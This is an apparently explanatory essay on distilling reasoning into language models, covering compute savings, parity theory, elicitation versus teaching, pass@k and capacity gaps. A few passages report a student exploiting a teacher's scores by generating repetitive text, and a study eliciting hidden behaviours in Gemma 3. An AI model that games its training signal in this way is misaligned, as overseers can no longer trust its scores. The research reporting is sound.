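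| Training | AIME 2024 | Teacher FLOP | Student FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text, first 400,000 prompts | 60% | 8.5 × 10²⁰ | 3.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Then more teacher's text, up to 2 million prompts | about 70% (extrapolated) | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| Or on-policy distillation, about 77,000 prompts | 70% | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ |

For the first 400,000 prompts, the teacher used more than twice as much compute to write the solutions as the student used to learn from them. The numbers in the second row are four times those in the first, so they appear to cover only the additional 1.6 million prompts.

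The size of the saving depends on who pays for the teacher's writing. If the text already exists, as OpenThoughts-3 did, only the student's training counts on the fine-tuning side:

(1.5 × 10²¹) / (8.4 × 10¹⁹ + 8.2 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 9

If somebody has to generate the text first, the saving is more than three times as large:

(3.4 × 10²¹ + 1.5 × 10²¹) / (8.4 × 10¹⁹ + 8.2 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 30

Thinking Machines Lab also gives a figure of 18 for GPU hours, because scoring runs efficiently in parallel and takes less time than its FLOP count suggests.

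All of these figures leave out the compute for the first 400,000 prompts, which both routes need. Counting from the base model and including the compute used to generate the teacher's text, the on-policy route takes about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP and the other route about 6.1 × 10²¹, so the saving falls to a factor of 4.4. Without the teacher's compute, the factor is about 3.4.

The factor of 9 is a rough estimate. No one ran the 2-million-prompt fine-tune, so its compute is extrapolated from a trend in which each further gain takes many more prompts. The teacher in the on-policy run was Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter model, but the table counts scoring as if the larger model had done it. Scoring with the smaller teacher would have taken about a quarter of the compute, so the factor of 9 is probably too low.

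All of this compute is far below the 15% threshold. Even if Qwen3-8B-Base had trained on only the 18 trillion tokens used for Qwen2.5, its pretraining would have taken about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The entire on-policy route, including the teacher's generation and scoring, would be 0.16% of that.

A second experiment comes closer to isolating the compute used for search. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL on mathematics problems, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. Because both started from the same weights, everything the teacher had gained came from its own RL run. The student reached the teacher's final level in fewer than 10 updates, compared with 70 for the RL run. It could also use shorter attempts and smaller batches, and together these savings meant it needed 50 to 100 times less compute. In another test, the student roughly matched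 the teacher after training on 5,120 attempts at a single problem.

### When the intermediate steps decide everything

In these experiments, the model without a teacher also improved, but more slowly. Theorists have also found a problem where training on final answers makes essentially no progress, while training on the steps succeeds almost immediately.

In the parity problem, a model receives a string of 64 bits and must output 1 if a secret subset of 32 positions contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible subsets, and a guess with 31 of the 32 positions right gives the correct answer only half the time, the same as chance. Gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, works by following small improvements, and this problem offers almost none.

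Now suppose each example also includes the working. The 32 secret bits form 16 pairs, and the working gives the parity of each pair, then the parity of pairs of those results, and so on through 31 steps. For a step in the first round, only 2,016 pairs of positions are possible. The correct pair matches the given result every time, and any other pair matches it about half the time, so a modest number of examples is enough to identify the correct pair. The learner can therefore do 31 small searches instead of one impossible search.

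*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) proved that the number of training updates grows polynomially with the length of the string when the steps are supplied. Without them, it grows exponentially. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, extended the result to a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A single update is enough with correct steps and slightly more than d² examples for strings of d bits.

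The proof needs strong assumptions. The bits are uniformly random, and the size of the secret subset is a power of two. The transformer has one layer, chooses where to attend based on position alone, and has a built-in function that turns the average of two bits into their parity. The hardness result covers only methods whose information about the data comes from slightly inaccurate gradients, and the exponential version also assumes an exponentially large set of examples. With fewer examples, the proven gap is much smaller. Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the secret subset quickly, so parity isn't hard for every method.

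Kim and Suzuki also ran the experiment on 64-bit strings, with 100,000 examples. The model trained only on final answers stayed at chance level, while the model given the correct earlier steps at each point in training solved the problem.

A reasoning trace from R1 is much messier than this, with detours, corrections and some errors, and the student has already learned a lot of mathematics. So the theorem doesn't predict how much a real student will gain. It does show that the value of supervised steps can't be converted into compute at a fixed rate. Whoever writes out the steps for parity must already have found the secret subset.

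### Thirty GPU hours

By 2026 the student's part took even less compute. Standard on-policy distillation needs a teacher running throughout training to score each new batch. *Lightning OPD* (Wu, Han and Cai, 2026) does the scoring only once. Before the distillation stage begins, the student writes one answer to each problem and the teacher scores every token. Training reuses the stored scores. This works because the student changes only modestly during the stage, so its early answers remain close to what it would write later.

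With this method, a student built on Qwen3-8B-Base reached 69.9% on AIME 2024 in 30 GPU hours: 10 to write the answers, 4 to score them and 16 to train. The standard method took 120 GPU hours and reached 68.5%. If the GPUs were H100s running at their theoretical peak the whole time, 30 GPU hours would be about 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or roughly 0.01% of the pretraining figure used above.

But the student started that stage at 63.7%, after supervised fine-tuning on solutions written by Qwen3-32B. The 30 hours don't include the fine-tuning or the generation of those solutions, so they account for a gain of only 6.2 points.

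Wu and colleagues also found that the same teacher should both write the initial text and score the student's answers. Fine-tuning on Qwen3-32B's text and then using QwQ-32B as the scorer lowered performance by 6.8 points, which erased the whole gain. The standard method lost 3.7 points.

### When a stronger teacher doesn't help

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, gave DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, two different teachers. The first was a copy of the same model that had been through further RL, and the student closed more than 80% of the gap between itself and that teacher. The second was DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model. It scored slightly higher than the first teacher, but the student didn't improve at all.

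The researchers think the 7B model was trained on the same data as the student, so the student had nothing new to learn from it. A reverse test supports this. They used the RL-trained copy as the student and its version from before RL as the teacher, and the student lost everything RL had added. With the 7B model as the teacher, the student fell to almost the same level, even though the 7B model had scored higher than the RL-trained copy.

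A teacher can also make a student worse if it reasons too differently from the student. In *Scaling Reasoning Efficiently via Relaxed On-Policy Distillation*, Ko, Abdali and colleagues (2026) taught the same 1.5B student with Microsoft's Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning, which scores 55.6% on AIME 2024. The student's score fell from 28.6% to 13.3%. With a 7B teacher derived from DeepSeek's distilled models, it rose instead to 37.1%.

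Measurements by Ko and colleagues also suggest that not every token provides a useful target, since teacher and student nearly agree on most tokens and the scores there are close to zero. Early in training on mathematics, the most negative 1% of scores accounted for about 96% of the total size of the updates. When they capped those scores and concentrated training on tokens where the student was uncertain, the student with Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning as its teacher ended at 32.1%.

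*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports another case in which the strongest available teacher failed. Success in that case depended on whether the teacher's token scores distinguished the student's correct attempts from its incorrect ones.

The teacher sometimes gives high scores to bad text. Thinking Machines Lab had called the reverse KL loss "unhackable", since a low loss means that the teacher assigns high probability to the student's output. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, found a counterexample with Qwen3-4B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student. After training, 99.4% of the student's answers reached the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. The teacher almost never produces such text itself, but it gave the student's repetitions high scores because once a sentence has repeated several times, another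 repetition is easy to predict. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, found the same problem with a different pair of models.

Cui and colleagues reduced the damage by excluding answers that hit the length limit. Li and colleagues, working with the same two Qwen models, got much better results by first fine-tuning the student on 200,000 of the teacher's answers, but this again requires compute for the teacher to write text.

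### Why long tasks are hard

The teacher's scores seem to help less as the student's answer gets longer. Li and colleagues cut off the student's attempts at various points and let the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, and 2 points higher when it took over after 16,000. Training worked best with answers of up to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. With limits of 10,000 and 15,000, it became unstable late in the run, and in the 15,000-token runs the instability began at the ends of the answers and spread backwards.

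Agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions, show a related pattern. *Know When to Stop, Where to Restart* (2026) examined 456 simulated retail customer-service tasks. Within each turn, the teacher's scores became less useful for distinguishing good continuations from bad ones as the text went on, and across turns they became less reliable after the student's first error.

Zhao and Yu (2026), in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, tested the natural explanation, that the student's mistakes lead to situations the teacher can't handle, by letting the teacher take over where the two models disagreed most. The teacher succeeded more often than the student had from the same points: 44% against 40% on household tasks, 10% against 6% on online shopping, and 28% against 19% on simulated science experiments. These margins are modest, but they suggest that the teacher could often still choose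 good actions.

After standard on-policy distillation, the student ran out of turns in about a third of the household and science tasks and more than half of the shopping tasks. Zhao and Yu blame the way the teacher scores each move. Looking around once more is usually a reasonable next move, so the teacher gives it a decent score each time, even when the student is running out of turns. RL would have given the whole attempt a zero if the student ran out.

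To fix this, they have the teacher finish tasks from up to 2,400 of these points, eight times each, and keep the points where enough of its attempts seem to succeed. They then fine-tune the teacher to score as if it had seen the successful ending. On the household tasks, this raised a 4-billion-parameter student's success rate from 66% with the ordinary teacher to 82%. But this search can require the compute to generate up to 19,200 attempts before the student's training begins.

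## Does the student's new ability come from the teacher or from the base?

Qwen2.5-32B had already trained on 18 trillion tokens when DeepSeek fine-tuned it on R1's reasoning. It may have learned most of the mathematics it needed from those tokens and lacked only the habit of working through hard problems at length. In that case, the teacher's text elicited an ability the base already had. Alternatively, the text may have taught the student to do something it couldn't do before.

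Distillation may teach the student a new ability or elicit one the base already had, and how much of the teacher's compute the student imports depends on which it does. If it teaches, the student receives the results of the teacher's training. If it elicits, the ability came from the base's own pretraining, and a much weaker source might have brought it out. Some Qwen models improve after fine-tuning on tiny human-curated datasets, or even after RL with random rewards, which suggests they already had a good deal of latent ability. The compute-ratio test fails in both cases, because a tiny amount of fine-tuning produces a large gain, but adding the teacher's compute to the ratio corrects the error only if the teacher supplied the ability.

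The two explanations predict different things:

| | If distillation elicits | If distillation teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | A few hundred examples give most of the gain | The gain keeps growing as the examples cover more ground |
| Wrong answers in the data | Little harm, if the examples still show how to work | Real harm, because the student learns the errors |
| pass@k at large k | The base catches up with the student | The student stays ahead |

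If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If it succeeds one time in a million, the chance is 0.03%. A single attempt would usually fail in both cases, so only many attempts can distinguish a weak ability from a missing one.

### What 920 solutions can do

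Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, tested how little of R1's text Qwen2.5-32B needs. They had R1 write one solution to each of the 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023. R1 got 85.4% right, and they kept the wrong solutions too. They then fine-tuned the base on these solutions for five epochs, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per example. The training covered at most 75 million tokens and used at most 0.0004% of the base's pretraining compute. DeepSeek's own distillation used more than a hundred times as much compute.

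For comparison, they tested three models that other groups had trained from the same base by RL, on between 8,000 and 57,000 problems:

| Benchmark | Base | Best of the three RL models | After 920 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.8 | 50.6 | 61.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3 | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| HMMT February 2025 (a harder school competition) | 1.9 | 20.9 | 34.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 34.9 | 57.7 | 60.0 |
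| MATH-500 | 70.1 | 90.7 | 93.8 |

According to Hu and colleagues, the distilled model learned a more flexible way of reasoning from the examples. The RL models, like the base, mostly worked through a fixed series of steps, while the distilled model wrote like R1, often using "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively". The researchers had GPT-4o count how often each model tried a different approach or questioned its own progress, and the distilled model did both far more often. When they blocked it from writing words typical of this style, its AIME 2024 score fell from 61.2% to 50.3%. It sometimes got around this by expressing its doubts in Chinese, which suggests that it had learned more than a set of phrases.

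The mathematics examples also raised the score on MMLU-Pro, a test that includes law and psychology, from 52.3% to 75.1%. R1's solutions to competition problems can hardly have taught the student law. But the three RL models also improved on that test, to between 62.9% and 70.9%, and part of any such gain comes from just learning to answer in the expected format. The base is very sensitive to format, and its AIME 2024 score dropped from 16.8% to 4.7% when the researchers put the question inside a standard chat template.

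*Beyond Scaling Law* (Wu, Jiang et al., 2025) reports even higher scores from a similar amount of data. The researchers selected 237 hard problems and fine-tuned a student on 965 solutions written by QwQ-32B, with several different solutions to each problem. The student scored 81.9% on AIME 2024 and 77.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 76.3% and 67.3% for its teacher. However, the student was DeepSeek's distilled 32B model, which had already trained on 800,000 samples and scored 65.6% and 53.5% before this fine-tuning.

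Their tests on models without that history are more useful here. With 1,000 solutions from each teacher, the AIME 2024 scores were:

| Student | Before | After R1's solutions | After QwQ-32B's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 17.5 | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| phi-4 (a smaller Microsoft model) | 17.9 | 42.9 | 50.6 |

The two students started with almost the same score, but the Qwen model gained far more from the same solutions. This fits the idea that training elicits ability already in the base, since the Qwen model may have had more latent skill than its starting score showed. But changing the teacher moved the Qwen model's result by ten points, so the text did more than bring out a fixed amount of ability. Using a higher-scoring teacher didn't help. With DeepSeek's distilled model as the student, QwQ-32B also worked better as a teacher than Qwen3-235B-A22B, which scores higher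 on both AIME tests.

Both studies used competition mathematics for training and for most of their testing. They show that a small dataset is enough for this kind of mathematics, but provide much less evidence about abilities that depend on many separate pieces of knowledge.

### Wrong numbers and shuffled steps

If a student learns mathematical content from its teacher, then spoiling the content should spoil the student. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tried this on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They began with 4,618 correct solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, damaged them in various ways and trained a separate model on each version. The scores below are averages over four mathematics benchmarks:

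| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7 |
| Correct solutions | 66.3 |
| The same number of solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All reasoning steps deleted, leaving only the final write-up | 49.5 |
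| All reasoning steps swapped for steps from other solutions | 44.5 |

A student trained on text where 70% of the digits were random still improved by five points. Random digits can't teach arithmetic, so the student must already have been able to do the arithmetic. It learned the order of work from the text, such as when to check a result or abandon an approach. Shuffling the steps destroyed that order. The model trained on shuffled steps began more than 92% of its answers with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider.

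The result for wrong answers is weaker evidence than it looks, because a long solution can contain one slip and be sound everywhere else. The student's performance also collapsed when every digit was random, so content matters past some point. Wu and colleagues found that removing the 170 solutions with errors or other faults from their 1,000 changed the AIME 2024 score by less than half a point. But such a small share of faulty text might do little harm even if the student was also learning new content.

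Li and colleagues add two more results suggesting that distillation elicits ability the base model already has. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small added set, worked about as well as full fine-tuning with less than 5% as many trainable parameters. They also gave undistilled models several attempts at each problem and counted a success if any was right. On a benchmark of olympiad problems, 2 to 16 attempts were enough to match one attempt by the distilled version. Llama-3.1-8B stayed below 10% even with eight attempts, and it gained little from distillation.

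### Does the base catch up with more attempts?

Sixteen attempts are too few to find the limit of what a base model can do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, allowed up to 1,024. In mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B, with RL-trained versions. The RL models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one benchmark, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts.

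They also followed the 7B model through a single RL run and tested it on 821 competition problems that it hadn't trained on:

| Stage | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 RL steps | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| After 300 RL steps | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| After 450 RL steps | 28.3 | 63.9 |

RL nearly tripled the model's single-attempt score but reduced the share of problems it could solve at all. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems given enough attempts. An RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base had also solved.

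*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) explains how GRPO can raise a model's accuracy on a single attempt while lowering its pass@k. When every attempt at a hard problem fails, that problem contributes nothing to the update, so the easier problems in the batch determine it. The update can then make correct solutions to the hard problem even rarer. In the paper's example, one model solves two of three problems 90% of the time and the third 0.3% of the time, while another solves each of them half the time. The first model has the higher average on one attempt, 60% against 50%, but the lower pass@256, 85% against 100%.

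By contrast, when Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek's distilled version of it, the distilled model stayed clearly ahead at every k they tried. For the 1.5-billion-parameter pair, Kim and colleagues report a pass@256 on AIME 2025 of 56.7% for the base and 70.0% for the distilled model. Doubling the base's attempts to 512 didn't raise its score. In the Qwen team's comparison, described in the last section, RL left pass@64 at 90.0% on AIME 2024 and 83.3% on AIME 2025, while on-policy distillation raised it to 93.3% and 86.7%.

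These differences are all small in absolute terms. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so the 1.5B student solved four more than its base, and the Qwen3 student solved one more on each test. The Qwen3 student had also trained on teachers' text before the comparison began. The agreement between three groups is better evidence than any single result.

Kim and colleagues then asked what in the teacher's text extends the range of problems a student can solve. They trained another copy of the 1.5B base on QwQ-32B's solutions, but only to problems that the base had solved at least once in 256 attempts. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but the base caught up when both models had many attempts at each problem, as it does after RL. Of 18 hard problems that the base had solved between one and four times in 256 attempts, this student could not solve 7 at all, and DeepSeek's distilled model could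 not solve 2. The researchers conclude that distillation extends the range of problems a model can solve only when it brings in new knowledge, and that learning reasoning patterns alone improves accuracy without extending that range.

The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. DeepSeek's student trained on 800,000 samples, while the comparison student trained on at most 30,000, all for problems the base could solve. The datasets therefore differ in size and difficulty as well as in knowledge. No one identified a specific fact or method that DeepSeek's student had gained.

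### Objections to pass@k

Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would have a 23% chance of solving a given problem in 256 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024, so a high pass@k could partly reflect luck.

Yue and colleagues checked by hand whether the base reached its correct answers through valid reasoning. Of 25 very hard school-level word problems that the base got right at least once, 24 had at least one correct solution with valid reasoning. Among the hardest AIME 2024 problems, 5 out of 6 did, excluding one unclear case. The measurement by Kim and colleagues is also evidence against luck. Their base left 13 problems unsolved after 256 attempts, and random guessing would be expected to solve about three of them in the next 256, but the base solved none.

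Other researchers have challenged the claim that RL can't expand the set of problems the base model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) summarizes the dispute. One reply is that RL does improve reasoning when the reasoning is judged by its steps as well as its final answer. Another is that longer and more carefully controlled RL runs expand the set of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues found that pass@k improved slightly when they increased the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32, and they don't claim to know what much larger runs would do.

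An experiment by Kim and colleagues also suggests that RL does more than make good answers more frequent. Fine-tuning a base model on its own correct solutions raised its test accuracy only from 62.6% to 63.4%. The same model reached 74.2% when it was trained on correct solutions from its RL-trained version. Both sets of solutions were correct, so RL must have changed something else that made them better to learn from.

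These replies matter for distillation because they make the contrast between it and RL less clear. The safer reading is that the modest RL runs of 2025 mostly elicited abilities the base model already had, and that distillation from a much stronger model also taught the student some new ones.

### Counting the bits a student absorbs

A more direct approach is to measure how much information the student takes from its training data. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define a quantity for this, called excess description length (EDL). It relies on a standard result: if a model gives the right answer a probability of p, then recording that answer with the model's help takes −log₂ p bits. An answer that the model thought had a one in four chance costs 2 bits, and an answer that it was sure of costs nothing. For n training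 examples,

EDL = (total bits for the n answers, each predicted just before the model trains on it) − n × (average bits per new answer after training)

The subtraction removes whatever the model never learned to predict. Random labels therefore give an EDL of about zero, however long the training lasts.

Two invented skills show the difference between eliciting and teaching. In the first, the questions look like "7 ? 3". The base can add, subtract, multiply and write the digits side by side, and it gives each a 25% probability of being what "?" means. The first answer, 21, takes 2 bits to encode and shows that "?" means multiply, so later answers take no more bits.

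In the second, a secret code gives each of 100 symbols one of 16 values at random. The base can only guess, so each symbol costs 4 bits the first time it appears and nothing afterwards. Examples arrive in random order, and some symbols take a long time to turn up. On average, the totals are:

| Examples | Operation: total EDL | Operation: per example | Code: total EDL | Code: per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
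| 1 | 2 bits | 2 | 0.04 bits | 0.04 |
| 10 | 2 bits | 0.2 | 2 bits | 0.2 |
| 100 | 2 bits | 0.02 | 107 bits | 1.1 |
| 200 | 2 bits | 0.01 | 239 bits | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 2 bits | 0.002 | 400 bits | 0.4 |

After ten examples, both students have absorbed about 2 bits. The student with the elicited skill has mastered its task, while the student being taught has learned less than a tenth of the code. EDL per example falls from the start for the elicited skill. For the taught skill, it rises until the student has seen most of the symbols and then falls. Donoway and colleagues propose these two patterns as the signatures of eliciting and teaching.

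The two bases would also score differently under pass@k. Given 16 attempts at an arithmetic question, the first base would answer correctly at least once 99% of the time. If a test asked the second base to decode ten different symbols at once, each attempt would have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of success.

Experiments on real models show similar contrasts. *Bits That Count* reports that when an ability is latent, a few bits from one example can often bring out a large part of the model's best performance. In related experiments, Donoway and colleagues first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication in one notation, and then measured how much information it needed for a related task. The earlier training reduced that amount by a factor of 10 to 100, so the related task no longer required teaching, only eliciting.

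Other researchers count adjustable parameters instead of bits. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training a few thousand to tens of thousands recovered 95%. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applies the idea to Google's Gemma 3. Training 5% of the parameters in a LoRA add-on was enough to bring out expressions of distress, a hidden behaviour the researchers already knew the model had. Getting the model to answer English questions in Greek took at least 25%. But Gemma can presumably write Greek when asked, so this test may be better at detecting unfamiliar habits than missing abilities.

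EDL depends on the training method, and so far it covers only supervised fine-tuning. A more serious problem for this question is that EDL doesn't measure how much compute it took to find the bits the student learns. In the parity problem from the last section, identifying the secret subset takes only about 61 bits. A student could learn them from a handful of worked examples, but gradient descent on final answers alone made no progress. A small EDL shows that the student had little left to learn, but finding that missing information may still have taken a lot of compute.

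### Different answers for different abilities

Distillation seems mostly to elicit an ability that a base as strong as Qwen2.5-32B already has to reason at length, check its work and change approach. Training on the 920 solutions raised the base's AIME 2024 score from 16.8% to 61.2%, and training on DeepSeek's 800,000 samples raised it to 72.6%, so about 0.1% as many samples gave four-fifths of the gain. The groups ran their tests differently, however, and Wu and colleagues measured DeepSeek's model at 65.6%, which would raise the share to about nine-tenths.

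Even so, ordinary worked solutions would not have produced the new ability. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on short solutions from a public dataset, its AIME 2024 score fell from 16.7% to 13.3%. Fine-tuning it on the long solutions instead raised the score to 40.0%. Somebody first had to build a model that reasons in this way, and for R1 the RL that did so took at most 4% of the compute used to pretrain the student's base. If the student takes over only this way of reasoning, the 4% may be a fairer measure of the compute it imports than the 95% for the teacher's pretraining. But the RL's contribution is hard to separate from that of the pretraining, because DeepSeek had little success with the same kind of RL on much smaller models.

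Solving familiar kinds of problems more reliably is also closer to eliciting an existing ability, since the base already solves them in some attempts. Using a teacher still saves compute. When Thinking Machines Lab distilled an RL-trained model into a fresh copy of its base, it needed 50 to 100 times less compute than the RL run.

When the base model fails a problem hundreds of times in a row, the evidence favours the teacher as the source of the student's ability to solve it, though that evidence comes from a few AIME problems and mostly from small models. The hidden-compute argument is strongest for these problems, because the student gets solutions it would have had almost no chance of finding by itself.

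Facts the base never learned also have to come from outside it, and each one has to appear in the data, like the symbols in the code. A textbook may supply these facts just as well as a teacher model, so teaching them to a student doesn't always require a teacher's compute.

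## How far does the base still limit what the student can learn?

DeepSeek's six students had the same teacher and trained on the same text, so most of the difference in their scores must come from their base models. A good teacher can improve a weak base a lot, but the weak base still ends up below a strong one. The base also limits factual knowledge more than reasoning.

### Six bases and one teacher

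The pretraining figures below are rough estimates from the usual formula, using 18 trillion tokens for the Qwen bases and the roughly 15 trillion that Meta reports for its Llama models. The scores come from *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The last row is the checkpoint that generated the reasoning data.

| Base | Pretraining FLOP | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating |
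|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1.6 × 10²³ | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1,205 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 7.6 × 10²³ | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1,189 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1,481 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1,691 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1,633 |
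| (Teacher checkpoint) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 74.0 | 95.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 | 1,687 |

Pretraining compute predicts these results well. On MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, the students rank in the order of their bases' compute, and on the other benchmarks only students next to each other in that order swap places. A straight line fitted to the GPQA scores, with compute on a logarithmic scale, accounts for about 96% of the variation, and scores rise by about 6 points with each doubling of compute. For AIME, the line accounts for 87% of the variation, and the rise is about 8 points per doubling. These slopes are rough because each line is fitted to only six models.

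The AIME fit is worse because the gains flatten. Going from the 1.5B base to the 7B one multiplies compute by 4.7 and adds 26.6 points, while going from 14B to 32B multiplies it by 2.3 and adds only 2.9. At those sizes the students are close to the teacher's 74.0%, so the teacher may be limiting them more than the base is. A larger base still helps on GPQA, where even the best student is more than five points behind the teacher.

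The compute ratio, by contrast, is almost useless for telling these students apart, since it was between 0.05% and 0.09% for all six. An assessor who knew only those figures would have had no reason to expect the 32B student to score two and a half times as high as the 1.5B one. (The table shows where the students finished, not how much each gained.)

The comparison has several confounds. All six bases trained on a similar number of tokens, so compute rises almost in step with parameter count, and the table can't separate their effects. DeepSeek also used a different learning rate for each student, from 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the largest to 10⁻⁴ for the smallest.

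The two smallest Qwen bases had extra mathematics training, which probably raised their students' math scores. Llama-3.1-8B gives some idea of how much, because its pretraining compute is within about 5% of the 7B Qwen model's. The Qwen student was 5.1 points ahead on AIME and 3.7 on MATH-500, but the two tied on GPQA and the Llama student was 2 points ahead on LiveCodeBench. Counting the extra training would barely change the compute estimates, since even another trillion tokens would add only about 6%. The content of a base's training data can therefore affect the student's results in ways that total compute doesn't reflect.

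The 70B student scored slightly below the 32B Qwen student on AIME, even though its base was pretrained with 1.8 times as much compute. That base was instruction-tuned, which may have helped or hurt, and there's no way to tell without a student trained from the plain 70B base.

A small dataset can also make a weak base look more limited than it is. Llama-3.1-8B gained little in the earlier experiment with 4,618 solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview. After training on DeepSeek's much larger dataset, it solved half of the AIME problems.

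### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

DeepSeek used only one teacher, so we can't tell from its results whether the 1.5B student would have learned more from a weaker one. Researchers have often found that, past some point, improving the teacher can make the student worse, an effect they call the capacity gap.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied this at Apple with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Their students learned from scratch by matching the teacher's probabilities for every token. Busbridge and colleagues fitted the results to a formula for the student's loss, L_S:

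L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L_T is the teacher's loss, and L₀ is the loss the student would have reached through ordinary training on the same amount of text. N is the student's parameter count, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and the other letters are constants. The formula predicts the measured losses to within about 1%.

Everything after the first L_T is the student's imitation error, the extra loss from failing to match the teacher. It shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer, and it grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher's probabilities are harder to reproduce. With invented numbers, three teachers might compare like this:

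| Teacher | Teacher's loss | Imitation error | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| Medium | 2.3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Strong | 2.0 | 0.6 | 2.6 |

The medium teacher produces the best student, although the strong teacher is best at the task. A larger student would make smaller imitation errors and could benefit from the strong teacher. In the fitted law, the loss of the teacher that produces the best student falls steadily as the student grows.

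Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's size and training data affected the student's loss only through the teacher's own loss. A small teacher with long training and a large one with short training were interchangeable if they predicted text equally well. The researchers therefore define the capacity gap, often described as a difference in size, as a difference in learning capacity. This includes both what a model can represent and how well training can find it.

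It isn't clear how far this carries over to R1's students, which were already pretrained and learned from written solutions, not full probabilities. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) did find a similar effect with reasoning traces. Models of up to 3 billion parameters didn't consistently benefit from long traces or larger teachers, and learned better from shorter, simpler reasoning. Mixing long and short traces worked better than using either alone.

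But Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, reran those experiments and added the students' scores from before distillation. In most cases, distillation had made the student worse at mathematics, so the comparison between teachers had mostly measured which one did less damage. The students were instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, which were already good at the benchmark problems, and runs with fewer updates did less harm, but Kajitsuka and colleagues leave the cause of the decline open. The original experiments had also kept only the problems that both teachers solved, which removed one of the stronger teacher's main advantages.

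They then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which teachers beat students by more than 30 points on average, and used every correct solution from each teacher. When they compared a 14B teacher with a 72B one, they saw signs of a capacity gap in 8 of the 11 tasks where distillation worked. When they compared a teacher that wrote short reasoning with one that wrote long reasoning, they saw such signs in only 2 of 10. Where the teachers' scores were far apart, the stronger teacher's students were as good or better. Most results come from single runs on small test sets, so the task counts are approximate. In a further test, the stronger teacher's advantage came mainly from supplying more correct solutions, and much less from better reasoning in each one.

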